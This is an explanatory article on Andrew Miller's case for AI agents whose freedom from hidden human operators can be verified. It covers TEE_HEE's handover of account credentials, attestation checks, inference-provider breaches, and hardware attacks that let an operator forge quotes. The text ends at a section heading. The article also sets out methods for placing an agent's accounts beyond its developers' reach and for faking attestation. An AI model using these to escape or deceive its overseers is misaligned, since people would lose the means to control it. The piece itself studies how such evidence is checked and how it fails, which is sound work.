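# Andrew Miller's case for AI agents whose autonomy can be checked

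## What Miller asks of anyone who calls an AI agent autonomous

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it, for example by posting on social media, answering email or moving money. Some agents have large public followings, and traders buy cryptocurrency tokens connected with some of them. These followers and traders usually have only the developer's word that no person is writing the posts or spending the money. Andrew Miller, a computer scientist known for his research on cryptocurrencies, and several collaborators argue that anyone who calls an agent autonomous should supply evidence that a stranger can check. They argue that secure hardware together with published code can provide this evidence.

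### Truth Terminal and the hidden operator

Their main example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared on Twitter (now X) in June 2024. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) describe it as an autonomous chatbot that "independently manages" its Twitter account and its own cryptocurrency wallet, and that became a millionaire in cryptocurrency. But in Nous Research's 2024 post *setting your pet rock free*, Miller and five co-signatories wrote that Truth Terminal needed a human to copy the model's answers and post them by hand, or at least to manage its passwords and keys.

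The two descriptions conflict over who had the login. Someone who saw only the posts could not have settled this, because a message looks the same whether a program posted it, a person copied it faithfully from the model, or a person made it up. The signatories grant that Truth Terminal's operator may have relayed the model's words honestly, and complain only that nobody outside could confirm it.

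They call this the "mechanical turk problem," after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player concealed inside. The problem is telling whether a human is making the decisions attributed to an AI. It reverses the more familiar worry about deepfakes, since a person is passing for a machine rather than a machine for a person.

The post's six signatories came from Nous Research, an AI company, and from Teleport, a project of the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots that is unrelated to the access-management company of the same name. Miller signed as socrates1024, his usual online name, and the Flashbots newsletter also lists him as an author under that handle. No passage is attributed to one person, so the post is evidence of what all six were willing to sign, and Miller's own views need separate support.

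### How Miller came to accept secure hardware

Miller came to the subject through Bitcoin. In *TEEs with Andrew Miller* (2024), an episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge, he recalled that he was a graduate student in augmented reality when Bitcoin caught his interest, and that he more or less started graduate school again. His first topic was consensus, the problem of getting computers that do not trust one another to agree on a single record. He earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland and became a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

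Miller turned next to privacy. Anyone can see the transactions on Bitcoin and Ethereum, and he wanted programs on such public ledgers to handle data that must stay secret, such as the bids in a sealed auction. He worked on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about secret data without revealing the data. He was also one of six people who generated the secret starting values for Zcash, a privacy-focused currency. Each participant had to destroy their part of the secret afterwards. Miller says the routine was to sleep on a mattress beside the computer for the day it took, then hit the machine with a sledgehammer.

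Miller avoided trusted execution environments (TEEs) for years. A TEE is a protected part of a computer that should prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering the program running inside it. Miller thought trusted hardware was "bad for users and bad for freedom", a view he had absorbed from opponents of digital copy protection, and a series of published security flaws in TEEs did not improve his opinion.

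Miller changed his mind because of a problem with the alternative, multiparty computation. A zero-knowledge proof only works for someone who already knows the secret data, and in an auction no one should know all the bids. Multiparty computation avoids this by splitting the data into shares held by different computers, which work out the result together without any one of them seeing all the data. Miller spent about three years on this approach. It was slow and awkward to program, but he could imagine gradually reducing those faults. Collusion was harder to address, because the people running the computers could pool their shares and read everything, and, as he told Zero Knowledge, "you can't even get them to prove to you they haven't done that". If each share sits inside a TEE, its operator should be unable to take it out and pool it, so Miller concluded that even a working system of multiparty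 computation would need TEEs.

His second reason was that some tasks need a step that nobody can undo, and he thought no cryptographic protocol supplies one by itself. For example, permission to use an account only once offers little protection if somebody can restore the computer to its earlier state and use the permission again.

Miller's conversion was less abrupt than it sounds. By 2018 he had already co-written *DelegaTEE*, which describes a design in which a TEE holds a person's login and lets other people use the account within limits. He also still sees weaknesses in TEEs. He has co-written research on how TEE-based systems leak secrets, and he told Zero Knowledge that Intel could build in a back door if it wanted to. He would prefer hardware that does not depend on one or two manufacturers, though he said he did not know how to make it.

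Miller had recently joined Flashbots when he gave the talk *SUAVE smart contract programming model* (2023). By the end of 2024 he was working on product at Teleport, according to *Andrew Miller on TEEs, account delegation, research, and the early days* (Habibian, 2024). Teleport's prototype lets a Twitter user send a friend a link that is good for one post from the user's account. Twitter offers outside programs only read access or full read and write access, so the user gives full access to a program in a TEE, which enforces the one-post limit. Miller credits the demonstration mainly to Xinyuan Sun and Ryan MacArthur. The three and a fourth colleague also used it in a livestreamed magic show, in which audience volunteers delegated their accounts and the accounts tweeted together (Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, *TEE-enabled Social Games*).

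Miller described a stronger version to Zero Knowledge. The owner goes through the "forgot password" procedure, but the new password goes to the TEE, and from then on only the TEE has it. He was talking about people's accounts, but if a language model controls such an account, the result is an AI agent whose developer cannot log in to its account. This is possible because the TEE keeps secrets from its own operator, a feature that once put Miller off.

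### How a computer can prove which program it is running

Suppose a club's treasurer runs a raffle on her own computer, and the members see only the winner's name. She could have changed the program so that her brother wins. If she runs the draw inside a TEE, she should be unable to interfere once it has started, but the members still need to know that she loaded the unaltered program.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which program a TEE is running. The processor first computes a measurement, a hash (or short fingerprint) of the loaded software. Changing a single line of the program produces a different measurement. Teleport's documentation, for example, lists its program's measurement as a 64-character string beginning a68f64dc. The processor then issues a quote, a signed certificate that contains the measurement and that anyone can trace to the chip maker's key. The treasurer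 cannot forge the signature, so she cannot pass off one program as another.

The treasurer publishes her source code so that members can tell which program the fingerprint belongs to. Any member can compile the code into a runnable program and compare its fingerprint with the one in the quote. This works only with a reproducible build, meaning that everyone who compiles the code gets the same program. Ordinary compiling often isn't reproducible, because the tools may write the date or a folder name into the program, and a single changed character changes the fingerprint. Somebody also has to read the code to check that the draw is fair.

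Even then, the treasurer might run the honest program ten times and announce only the draw she likes. Miller counts such replay attacks among the pitfalls developers must handle. He told Zero Knowledge that the remedy generally involves tying the program to a blockchain, a shared ledger she cannot roll back.

The same procedure works when the program is a service on the internet. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a private chat system in which the user's computer checks that the server is genuine and is running the expected code inside a TEE. For an AI agent, its followers check the program that controls its accounts.

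### The argument in six steps

The case in the Nous Research post comes down to the following steps.

1. Whoever has an agent's password or wallet key can act as the agent unnoticed. The developer can write a post, delete one or send money. A developer who controls the program can also change how the agent behaves, and followers cannot tell.
2. Outsiders cannot check a promise not to interfere. Carelessness may expose a broken promise, but a promise kept and a promise skilfully broken leave the same public record.
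3. Nobody can prove having forgotten a password. A developer who deletes one copy may have another, or may simply remember it.
4. The credentials must therefore originate where no human can reach them, inside a TEE, and must never leave it. The agent's program then has exclusive control: it alone holds the passwords and keys to the agent's accounts and money.
5. The code must be public, and outsiders must be able to match it to a quote. Otherwise the sealed program might contain an instruction to hand the password to its author.
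6. An agent that lacks this evidence does not deserve to be called autonomous.

The first three steps are factual and hard to dispute. Miller's experience with Zcash illustrates the third, since destroying a computer with a sledgehammer doesn't prove to the public that no copy of the secret ever left the room. Steps four and five are engineering conclusions that hold for anyone who wants proof, provided the hardware does what its maker promises. The signatories go further, asserting that exclusive ownership is "only achievable via TEEs". Miller was more careful when he spoke for himself a little earlier. He told Zero Knowledge that the irreversible step he wanted might not require trusted hardware, although he could think of nothing else that would fit.

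The sixth step is a demand about standards of proof, and the signatories overstate it. They write that an AI without an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet", but missing evidence only leaves the question open. Truth Terminal, for example, may have had a scrupulous operator who never altered a word. The signatories put the point better elsewhere in the post, where they say that nobody can prove an AI acts on its own as long as someone has the means to control it.

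Miller's demand is reasonable as a rule about who must supply the evidence. The developer is the one person in a position to produce it, and often gains from being believed. Producing it doesn't take unusual hardware either, since Miller told Zero Knowledge that ordinary server chips now come with TEEs built in, whether or not the buyer asked for one. A joke account with no money attached hardly needs such proof, and its readers may not care who writes the jokes. The case for requiring proof is stronger when people buy a token because they believe a machine is acting alone.

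Miller has supported parts of this argument under his own name. He has described recovering a password into a TEE, which is the technique used in step four, and his complaint about colluding computers makes the same point as step two in another setting. The point about forgetting, the conclusion about puppets, and the application of the whole argument to AI agents come only from the joint post. Miller has discussed agents elsewhere, including in a segment on TEE-based internet agents in his December 2024 interview with Habibian.

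Miller later argued, as Zhixiong Pan paraphrases him from a November 2025 event for Ethereum developers, that reputation systems tend to favour incumbents and are prone to failure, so a good track record is a poor substitute for a check. He suggested that open-source agents might enter a TEE and assess the security of closed-source agents there. The public would then have to trust an inspector whose code is public, instead of reading the inspected agent's code. This is a weaker requirement than step five, and companies with trade secrets could meet it more easily.

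### Which kind of autonomy the argument concerns

People use "autonomous" to mean at least three things about an AI agent: that no hidden person operates it, that it makes its own decisions, and that nobody can switch it off. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. The six steps concern only the first, and "verifiable autonomy" here means that outsiders can check that no hidden person operates the agent.

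Even this property leaves the developer a lot of influence. The signatories want no human controlling the agent "besides setting up the system", which can include choosing the model and writing its instructions. A developer can instruct an agent to praise a certain product without breaking this rule, as long as nobody changes the instruction afterwards and it is in the published code, where followers can read it and discount the praise.

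Satisfying the six steps is different from making independent decisions. A program that posts the temperature every morning could satisfy all six, and it decides nothing. The signatories blur this difference towards the end of the Nous Research post by describing AIs as "genuine subjects" with their own values and a right to refuse requests. Nothing in their argument supports that description, since a quote identifies the program that is running but is no evidence that the program has values or good judgement.

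The signatories concede that they can switch off TEE_HEE, the agent they built to demonstrate their method. It runs on a single machine, and they say they "can simply pull the power plug". Their argument therefore rules out the developer forging the agent's posts, but the developer can still stop new posts by shutting the agent down.

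## Building an agent that its makers cannot secretly run

On 29 October 2024, members of Teleport and Nous Research released TEE_HEE, an AI agent that posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. They wanted to show that developers can give a program control of an account and keep no access themselves. Phala, whose software the agent ran on, says it started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, and the developers published the code about four hours later. TEE_HEE was a proof of concept, and its builders planned for it to have exclusive control for only seven days.

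### From lending an account to giving it away

The technique grew out of earlier work on lending accounts. Someone who wants an assistant to answer part of their email usually has to hand over the password, which gives the assistant access to the whole mailbox. *DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018), which Miller co-wrote, proposed giving the password to a TEE that enforces the owner's rules. In one example, a conference organiser lets an assistant read and answer messages about the conference, but not delete anything or write to new addresses. The team built versions for email, PayPal, card payments and websites that require a login, and none needed the service's cooperation.

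Teleport added a language model to its single-use links for posting on X. According to the project's documentation, Account-Link's *Teleport*, an account's owner can set a condition in plain English, such as allowing only good-natured posts about cats, and OpenAI's GPT-4o then decides whether a friend's post meets it. The model can block a post but does not write any.

For Bobu's Magic Show, the livestreamed performance with borrowed accounts, Sun and colleagues guarded against replay attacks by having a program on the Arbitrum blockchain record each use of a volunteer's permission. The volunteers kept their passwords and could withdraw permission at any time. Sun and colleagues call this partial encumbrance, where encumbrance means placing a key or password under a program's rules so that even its nominal owner can use it only as the rules allow. They thought this was enough for a magic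 show, but suggested encumbering the whole account when more is at stake. TEE_HEE's builders fully encumbered the agent's X account and had a language model write the posts.

### The handover, step by step

TEE_HEE ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) inside Intel's TDX, a type of TEE found in server processors. A software framework called dstack set up the machine without an administrator login or remote access. The developers could stop the machine, but they could not look inside it or send it commands.

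Securing the wallet took a single step. Anyone who knows an Ethereum address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money there. The program generated the wallet's key inside the TEE and never sent it out, so no human ever had a copy.

The X account was harder to hand over because it started with a password that the developers knew. The program had to make that knowledge useless. The post from Nous Research gives this order:

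1. The developers supply the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checks that this account has none, then replaces its password with a new one generated inside the TEE.
2. The program logs in to X through a browser it controls and replaces that password too.
3. It makes the secured email account the contact address for X and deletes any phone number.
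4. It disconnects all linked apps and ends all open sessions.
5. It obtains an access token, a credential that lets software post without using the password.

Even after the program replaces the X password, a developer could try to get back in by clicking "forgot password" and waiting for X to send a reset link to the contact address or a code to the phone. The program therefore secures the email account first, so that he can no longer open it. An app he linked earlier would have its own permission to post, and a browser he left logged in might stay logged in, so the program disconnects the apps and ends those sessions. It obtains the agent's own token last, because disconnecting the apps would otherwise remove that token too.

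The timing of the quote matters just as much, because the quote is evidence of a handover only if the program cannot produce it until the handover has succeeded. A program can add a short piece of data to its quote, and TEE_HEE's program added the name of its X account. Had it done so at the start, the developers could have collected the quote, stopped the machine and gone on using the old password, leaving outsiders with a genuine quote for an account that humans still ran. The signatories say the program produced the quote immediately after the password reset. Anyone checking should confirm in the code that the program had also removed the phone number, apps and sessions by then.

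### Why a wallet is easier to hand over than an account

No company can reset an Ethereum key, so keeping the key secret is enough to control the wallet. But X stores its accounts on its own computers, so its staff can suspend the agent, delete its posts or give somebody else access, and no TEE outside the company can prevent this. The email provider is another weak point, because whoever runs its servers could in principle read a password reset link. The builders could have avoided this by running an email server inside the TEE, but they chose Cock.li because its password page was easy to automate.

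X also requires a developer account before software can post. During the magic show, Sun and colleagues noticed that the account's owner could halt everything by revoking access. TEE_HEE needed such an account too, according to the code repository that Nous Research and Teleport published. The account's owner could presumably have silenced the agent, though not written its posts.

The signatories mention that the agent could rely on the wallet alone by signing each post with its private key, and followers could disregard any post without a valid signature. X could still delete posts but could not forge them. But followers would have to check the signatures themselves, and many would probably read whatever appeared under the agent's name.

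### The limits the builders disclosed

The signatories disclosed that they could unplug the single machine and that the language model ran outside the TEE. The TEE contained the account credentials, the agent's memory and the program that controlled when it posted. To generate text, that program sent a query to OpenRouter, a service that forwards queries to models run by various companies. The signatories say they simply trusted OpenRouter to handle these queries faithfully.

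Suppose an employee at OpenRouter intercepts a query and types a reply urging people to buy a certain coin. The reply arrives in the same form as a model's answer, and the agent posts it. An encrypted connection can verify that the text came from OpenRouter, but not that a model wrote it. The quote remains valid because the code has not changed and nobody has learned the password, even though a human is writing the agent's posts. This is the same mechanical turk problem, except that the human works at a different company. TEE_HEE still improved on an ordinary agent, because its developers would have needed OpenRouter's help to write its posts themselves.

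Another disclosed limit was that, seven days after launch, the program would print the account credentials in a log that the administrator could read. Without this release, a crash could have locked everyone out of the account for good. The builders also wanted to be able to move the account to a new agent. But their repository lists "technically irreversible" transfer of control as a core requirement for true autonomy. TEE_HEE did not meet that requirement even on its first day, because its code already contained the instruction to give the account back.

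Phala disclosed a further gap: the build of the operating system beneath the agent was not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could not count on rebuilding an exact copy from source code, so they had to inspect the finished system.

### A week of posts

Suppose the agent posts every 30 minutes for seven days and praises a coin on day 3. If the hardware worked and the published code matched the running program, a follower can conclude that the developers did not log in and write the post, because they had neither the password nor any other way into the account. The follower must also trust that X and the email provider did not let anyone in. Even then, the follower cannot conclude that a language model wrote the post, since someone at OpenRouter could have supplied the text.

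An empty slot is harder to interpret. A crash, a fault at X and a pulled plug would all leave the same gap.

Day 8 begins with slot 337, after the program has released the credentials. If the account praises the coin again, the program may have written the post, or the administrator may have logged in and written it. The quote can't show which, although its signature is as genuine as it was on day 3. The quote certifies a program written to release the password after a week, and a follower who checked the signature without reading the code would miss this.

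After the account credentials were released, the administrator could delete embarrassing posts from the first week, so someone who first looked at the account in the second week might see only a selection. This possibility does not cast doubt on who wrote the day 3 post. The agent may have kept exclusive control of its wallet for longer, since the signatories describe releasing the account credentials and say that the wallet's key never leaves the TEE.

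Under this schedule, the release fell on 5 November 2024. After that, the administrator would have had to repeat the whole handover and publish a new quote to restore exclusive control.

### Whether only secure hardware can do this

The signatories claim that exclusive ownership is possible only with TEEs, not with zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation. They are right about zero-knowledge proofs because, as Sun and colleagues explain, whoever makes a proof about a password has to know the password, and so could steal the account. Sun and colleagues also considered zkTLS, which proves what passed between a user and a website. The user acts first and proves it afterwards, so a volunteer in the magic show could have refused to post.

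Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. It does not help much here either, because the result is also encrypted and X will not accept an encrypted password. Somebody has to decrypt the password before the agent can log in, and whoever can decrypt it can read it.

The claim is too strong for multiparty computation. Five organisations could each hold a share of a wallet key, with any three able to approve a payment together. A developer who ran one of the five would need two of the others to collude. An X password is harder to handle this way because the organisations would have to log in jointly, but Sun and colleagues accept that multiparty computation can sometimes split up credentials if the participants do not collude. Miller was one of those colleagues, and he and Sun also put their names to the TEE_HEE post.

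The best defence of the signatories' claim is Miller's old complaint that collusion leaves no trace. But a TEE also requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer, and someone who broke into one might leave no trace either. A TEE is better evidence of exclusive control than five computers all run by the developer's friends, but five computers each run by a different rival company may be more trustworthy than a single chip.

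A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold funds without a secret key and pay them out only under its published rules. This gives it exclusive control of the money without a TEE. But this doesn't solve the problem for an AI agent, because a contract on a public blockchain cannot keep a password secret, and a language model is far too large to run there. If the model runs elsewhere and sends the contract its decisions, whoever controls that connection can send decisions of their own.

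In 2018, Matetic and colleagues made a narrower claim for hardware. They asked how an owner could lend an account without a TEE or the service's help. The owner could stay online and pass on every request, or give the borrower a program with the password scrambled inside it. But cryptographers have proved that no general method can scramble programs perfectly, and Matetic and colleagues judged that a weaker form would be far too slow. The borrower could also get around any limit on use by running a fresh copy of the program. The researchers concluded that Intel's SGX, an older TEE, was required for "our problem as stated", and noted that PayPal could easily offer limited delegation itself. The signatories similarly concede that autonomous agents could run easily on X if the company handled logins in a TEE that outsiders could check. Their claim is therefore sound only where the platform will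 not help and no group of outsiders is trusted to hold the shares.

The methods also work together. TEE_HEE used a zero-knowledge proof because its developers could not publish its configuration file, which identified the program to run but also contained secret access keys. Phala describes a proof that showed, without revealing the keys, that the file matched the fingerprint in the quote and pointed to the published program.

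### What became of dstack

The idea for dstack came from Miller. His forum post *Dstack* presented a prototype of under 1,000 lines in which several TEEs share one key. A new machine has to present a quote before an existing one gives it a copy of the key. Phala's staff replied that they had built their own version after he shared the idea, and Phala's *Acknowledgement* credits him with the original concept. TEE_HEE ran on Phala's version.

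TEE_HEE used only one machine, a weakness that later versions of dstack address. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) explains that a TEE normally encrypts its stored data with a key tied to its own processor, so no other machine can read the data if that one fails. In dstack, a separate service issues keys according to a program's code and configuration, which lets the same program resume on another machine. The service can copy its master key to every computer that runs it, but then a break-in at one exposes the key. It can instead split the key by multiparty computation. If using the key takes three shares, an intruder who breaks into two computers learns nothing about it.

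The software is now used well beyond experiments like TEE_HEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), a Linux Foundation group that promotes TEEs, took on dstack as a project. According to the dstack repository, Miller is one of three original contributors, and OpenRouter now offers models from providers that run on dstack.

An agent that can move between machines is harder to unplug. The newer design also lets people replace the agent's program. A smart contract lists the approved versions, and the key service gives the agent's secrets only to those. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a new version might need signatures from developers, security auditors and community representatives. Whoever controls enough signatures could approve a version that prints the password. If the developers held enough of them, they could still take the account back, but not secretly, because the approval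 would appear on a public blockchain.

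## Checking the claim, and how the check can mislead

Anyone with the quote and the published code can check an agent like TEE_HEE without the developers' help. Few followers have the skill, so most will depend on a volunteer or a hired auditor. The check has five parts, and an agent can pass four of them and still be controlled by a human.

### The check, in order

The checker first verifies that the quote's signature traces back to the chip maker. If the signature fails, the quote is worthless. The checker then looks at the state of the hardware. A quote from Intel's TDX includes a security version number and the protected machine's settings, according to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which Miller wrote with Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues. If the version number is old, the machine may have flaws that Intel has since fixed. If Intel has revoked the machine's certificate, somebody may have stolen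 its signing key.

The quote also has to be recent, because the operator could hand out a genuine quote from a machine he has since shut down. To check, the checker can send a random number and see whether it comes back in the 64 bytes of the quote that the program fills in. TEE_HEE's developers posted their quote as a file in a public code repository, which was evidence that the program had run, but not that it was still running.

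Next, the checker rebuilds the published code and compares measurements. A TDX quote holds several, and Phala published a worked check of TEE_HEE's. Four registers record what the machine loaded. The last one works as a log that software can add to but not erase. It starts as a string of zeros, R₀, and each new entry eᵢ changes it to

Rᵢ = SHA-384(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. TEE_HEE's log had three entries: the fingerprints of the operating system's files, of the configuration file that named the agent's program, and of a certificate. Anyone can put the three through the formula and compare the result with the register in the quote. Altering, dropping or reordering an entry gives a different result.

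A mismatch means either that different software is running or that the build isn't reproducible, and a checker can't tell which from the numbers alone. TEE_HEE's checkers could match the quote to a packaged program, then download and inspect the package. But Phala only encouraged developers to make such packages reproducible in future, so the link from the package back to the source code was weaker. Two of the other registers in the quote that Phala printed contain only zeros, their value before the machine records anything. A careful checker would have asked which register covered the core of the operating system.

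Once the measurements match, somebody has to read the code for ways a human could steer the agent. Miller describes the basic method in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) as looking for places where whoever configures the machine could change what runs, or what the program can reach, without the change appearing in the quote. An agent might fetch instructions from its developer's website every morning, or accept a setting that sends its queries to a server the developer owns. If the reader overlooks the line that allows this, nothing looks wrong, because the signature and the measurements are still correct.

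The checker must then confirm that the quote covers the account in question. Suppose a developer seals one copy of his agent in a TEE with an account nobody follows, and writes the posts on the popular account himself. The quote from the sealed copy is genuine, so followers can catch him only if they notice that it names the wrong account or no account. TEE_HEE's quote included the name of its X account for this reason.

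Finally, the checker finds out who can change the software later. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attack that shows why this matters. On 31 May and 1 June 2026, an outsider exploited a missing permission check in the company's cloud service to replace the start-up script on about 100 protected machines. The new script ran inside the TEEs and copied out their secrets, even though the chips and the attestation system were working normally. The attack went on for about a day before a customer noticed something odd.

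Phala had meant for only a machine's owner to be able to replace that script. Even that gives the owner too much power over an agent, because the owner is usually the developer, who could use the same feature to copy the agent's password. A quote saved before the change would still look valid. The attack could not affect machines whose keys were controlled by a smart contract. An agent fails this part of the check if one person can replace its program without leaving a public record.

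### What went wrong in November 2026

Miller's article, published in November 2026, is the main recent evidence on how such checks fail. It concerns companies that sell private inference, which means running an AI model for customers inside a TEE so that the provider should be unable to read their prompts. None of its cases is an agent that claimed to be free of human control, but the technology is much the same, and the companies build on dstack, the software that underlies TEE_HEE.

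Private inference is also an obvious remedy for TEE_HEE's reliance on OpenRouter. An agent's program could require an attestation quote from the model's server and reject answers from any other source. How well private inference works in practice therefore matters to anyone trying to improve on TEE_HEE.

Miller was writing just after a large test of AI providers. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, put fake secrets into two million prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore reported breaches at three providers. OpenRouter then dropped three providers, which it announced without naming them in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Miller reports that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

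Phala, which serves models only from TEEs, is on that list, but Miller thinks a TEE in proper use would have stopped the intruders. The server they reached was running in a developer bypass mode, a setting for testing that should never handle customers' data. They had also broken into a monitoring system outside the TEE's protection. Miller adds that an open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported similar problems with Phala's customer traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

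NEAR AI's TEE, by contrast, was on and working. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker combined a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, with another in NEAR AI's own software to run code inside the protected machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have watched customers' requests on that machine, including confidential ones. Checking the signature and the measurements would not have helped, because the flaws were in the software the company had published. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents, but these were on an older system outside the TEE, so they are not evidence about sealed agents.

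Even an accidental flaw of this kind is a problem in a model service, but in an agent the developer might have left it there on purpose. He could publish all his code, let everyone verify the quote, and later exploit a weakness only he had noticed. If somebody found it, he could call it a mistake.

Reviewers came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. According to Miller, teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it pointed out that some of SGLang's controls had no password, and in September it noted that only one program separated those controls from the outside world. But, as teemoon acknowledges, it missed the two flaws that let the attacker through.

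The third case is Venice, which resells access to models and advertises end-to-end encryption. A security researcher who goes by KTibow found a weakness in the design that would let an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, read the model's answers. Miller does not report that anyone exploited it. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed the problem. Juraj Bednar, a Slovak privacy activist, did two of those reviews, and Miller did another.

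Publishing code protects people only if someone competent examines it, and Miller's own miss suggests that one competent examiner is not enough. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, which zkSecurity did on dstack in 2025, and of no reward scheme for people who report flaws in these services. An agent with a small following would probably get less attention than a company handling billions of words a day.

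These cases don't show that TEEs make a service less safe. Three dropped providers are too few for a comparison, and OpenRouter notes that some affected providers have not commented publicly. Published code and quotes also let strangers find the Venice flaw and trace what happened at NEAR AI. Moore, testing providers from the outside, needed two million baited prompts to learn what they did with customers' data.

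An agent that only posts every half hour can be much simpler and easier to review than a model server, which gives attackers many chances by accepting requests from strangers all day. But while a model service's customers mostly fear that somebody will read their data, an agent's followers fear that its own developer will write its posts, and the developer chose the software and may own the computer.

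### When the operator owns the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on TEEs, called TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to the server connects a device to the wiring between the processor and its memory. Researchers used TEE.fail and WireTap to extract the keys that Intel's older SGX system uses to sign quotes. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* warns that the techniques also affect TDX, the type of TEE that TEE_HEE used. According to Rezabek and colleagues, such attacks cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD treat them as out of scope, meaning they never promised to protect a TEE from someone who tampers with the hardware.

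That position is reasonable for a bank renting computers from Google, since Google's guards keep strangers away from the machines. It is much less reassuring when the agent's operator keeps the server in his office. He could extract the signing key, run an altered copy of the agent outside any TEE, and sign a quote stating that the published program was running inside one. The signature would be valid, the measurements would match, and the quote would include the right account. He could still read the password and post whatever he liked.

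In 2024 Phala assured TEE_HEE's followers that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent. Because of the attacks, that assurance no longer holds. The attacks also make Miller's old complaint about collusion apply to TEEs themselves, since an operator alone with his server can't prove that he left it untouched.

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the Flashbots forum, replies that the weakness reflects what customers have been willing to pay for. Intel removed a memory protection from SGX because it slowed the chip down. The essay argues that most buyers will not give up more than a few percent of performance for security, so the strongest hardware defences have gone into bank cards and SIM cards. It proposes open chip designs that independent laboratories can inspect, and systems that combine chips from several manufacturers. Miller gave feedback on the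 essay but did not write it.

This is a good argument for building better chips. The essay's complaint that people judge TEEs by today's products and rival methods by what they might become is also fair. But a follower who wants to know who wrote this morning's post has to judge the chip the agent runs on now.

### Tying a quote to a data centre

A quote identifies the program but not the computer's location, so a quote from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a garage. Miller, Rezabek and their colleagues offer a remedy that works with existing chips. It adds a second signed statement from a TPM, a security chip found in many servers. The cloud company certifies its own TPMs, so the second signature can show that a machine belongs to, say, Google.

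Two signatures are not enough, because an attacker could run the agent at home and forward requests meant for the TPM to an honest server in the cloud. The design therefore links the two signed quotes. The protected machine includes a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key in its own quote. Both quotes must contain the checker's random number, and the start-up measurements that appear in both must match. On servers where the customer controls the underlying software, the TPM will use its key only if that software started in an approved state. The team built the system on Google Cloud and formally proved that it resists this forwarding attack, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

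The most important assumption is that the cloud company won't attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. That argument is plausible when Google hosts a chatbot whose wallet holds a modest sum. It is less certain for a single technician with access to the building, or for a small hosting firm whose main customer is the agent's developer. Followers must also accept that the cloud company can switch the agent off.

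Few cloud companies offer the TPM access that the full design needs. Flashbots reports that a simpler check is already available. Each TDX quote comes with a number identifying the hardware, and Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up whether that number belongs to one of its machines. Intel has described a similar scheme that any hosting company could adopt, but Flashbots knew of no release date. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper that shares its name, maintains its own hardware database.

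Without proof of location, an agent's developer could cheat alone with a server and $1,000. Requiring that proof means he would need help from someone inside the data centre, or a flaw in the software.

### Proving where the words came from

Even a sealed agent in a guarded data centre may post words that a person typed at the other end of its connection to the model. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a way to check an agent's calls to outside services without trusting whoever runs the agent. Each agent has an identity document listing its model, its other services and the method for checking each one. Each output comes with proofs that the listed services supplied the answers behind it. The combined proof fails against an attacker who can defeat even one of the methods.

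For calls to a language model, Grigor and colleagues mostly favour Web Proofs, a form of the zkTLS technique considered for the magic show. The computer running the agent and an independent notary together run the encrypted connection to the model company. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the agent's computer sees the text. The notary then signs a sealed record of the exchange. The operator can show followers parts of this record while hiding others, such as the password for the model service. Followers have to trust the notary, who could collude with the operator and sign a false record.

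The alternative is to send the call through a TEE that attests to what passed. This is faster, but everything is readable inside the TEE. Grigor and colleagues used both methods in VeriTrade, a test agent that trades cryptocurrency. It collected prices and prediction-market data through a TEE, and got trading decisions, each with a Web Proof, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Over 20 runs, a decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a Web Proof, and 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through a TEE.

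Grigor and colleagues say that a call using Web Proofs typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. This is more accurate for short conversations than for long ones. Across five models, the first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message, the range was 1.9 to 7.9 times, with four of the five models above three. The ratio grows because each request resends the whole conversation. A few extra seconds hardly matter for an agent that posts every half hour.

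How much of TEE_HEE's gap this closes depends on where the connection ends. A Web Proof for a call to OpenRouter would show that OpenRouter sent the text, which nobody disputed. To show that the text came from the company that runs the model, the agent would have to connect to that company directly. VET then assumes that the company is honest, so an employee there could still type the answer undetected. The operator could also write a post himself and instruct the model to repeat it. If he hides that part of the prompt, followers will see genuine model output without seeing that he wrote it.

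VET does not stop the operator from withholding, delaying or reusing answers either, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge. VeriTrade's operator could request ten decisions and publish only the one he liked. A TEE helps with both problems, because the published program writes the prompts and decides when to ask. A program in a TEE that connects directly to the model company can also use ordinary encryption to confirm whose server answered. The Web Proof adds a signature that does not depend on the agent's chip, so an operator who stole the chip's signing key could not forge it.

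Only private inference addresses the risk from the employee at the model company, because the model's server would then supply its own quote. Miller notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published papers on the idea, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it. Followers of an agent built this way would have two quotes to check, but a bypass mode or an overlooked flaw at the model company could still let somebody else choose the agent's words.

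## What a successful check does for fraud, commitments and accountability

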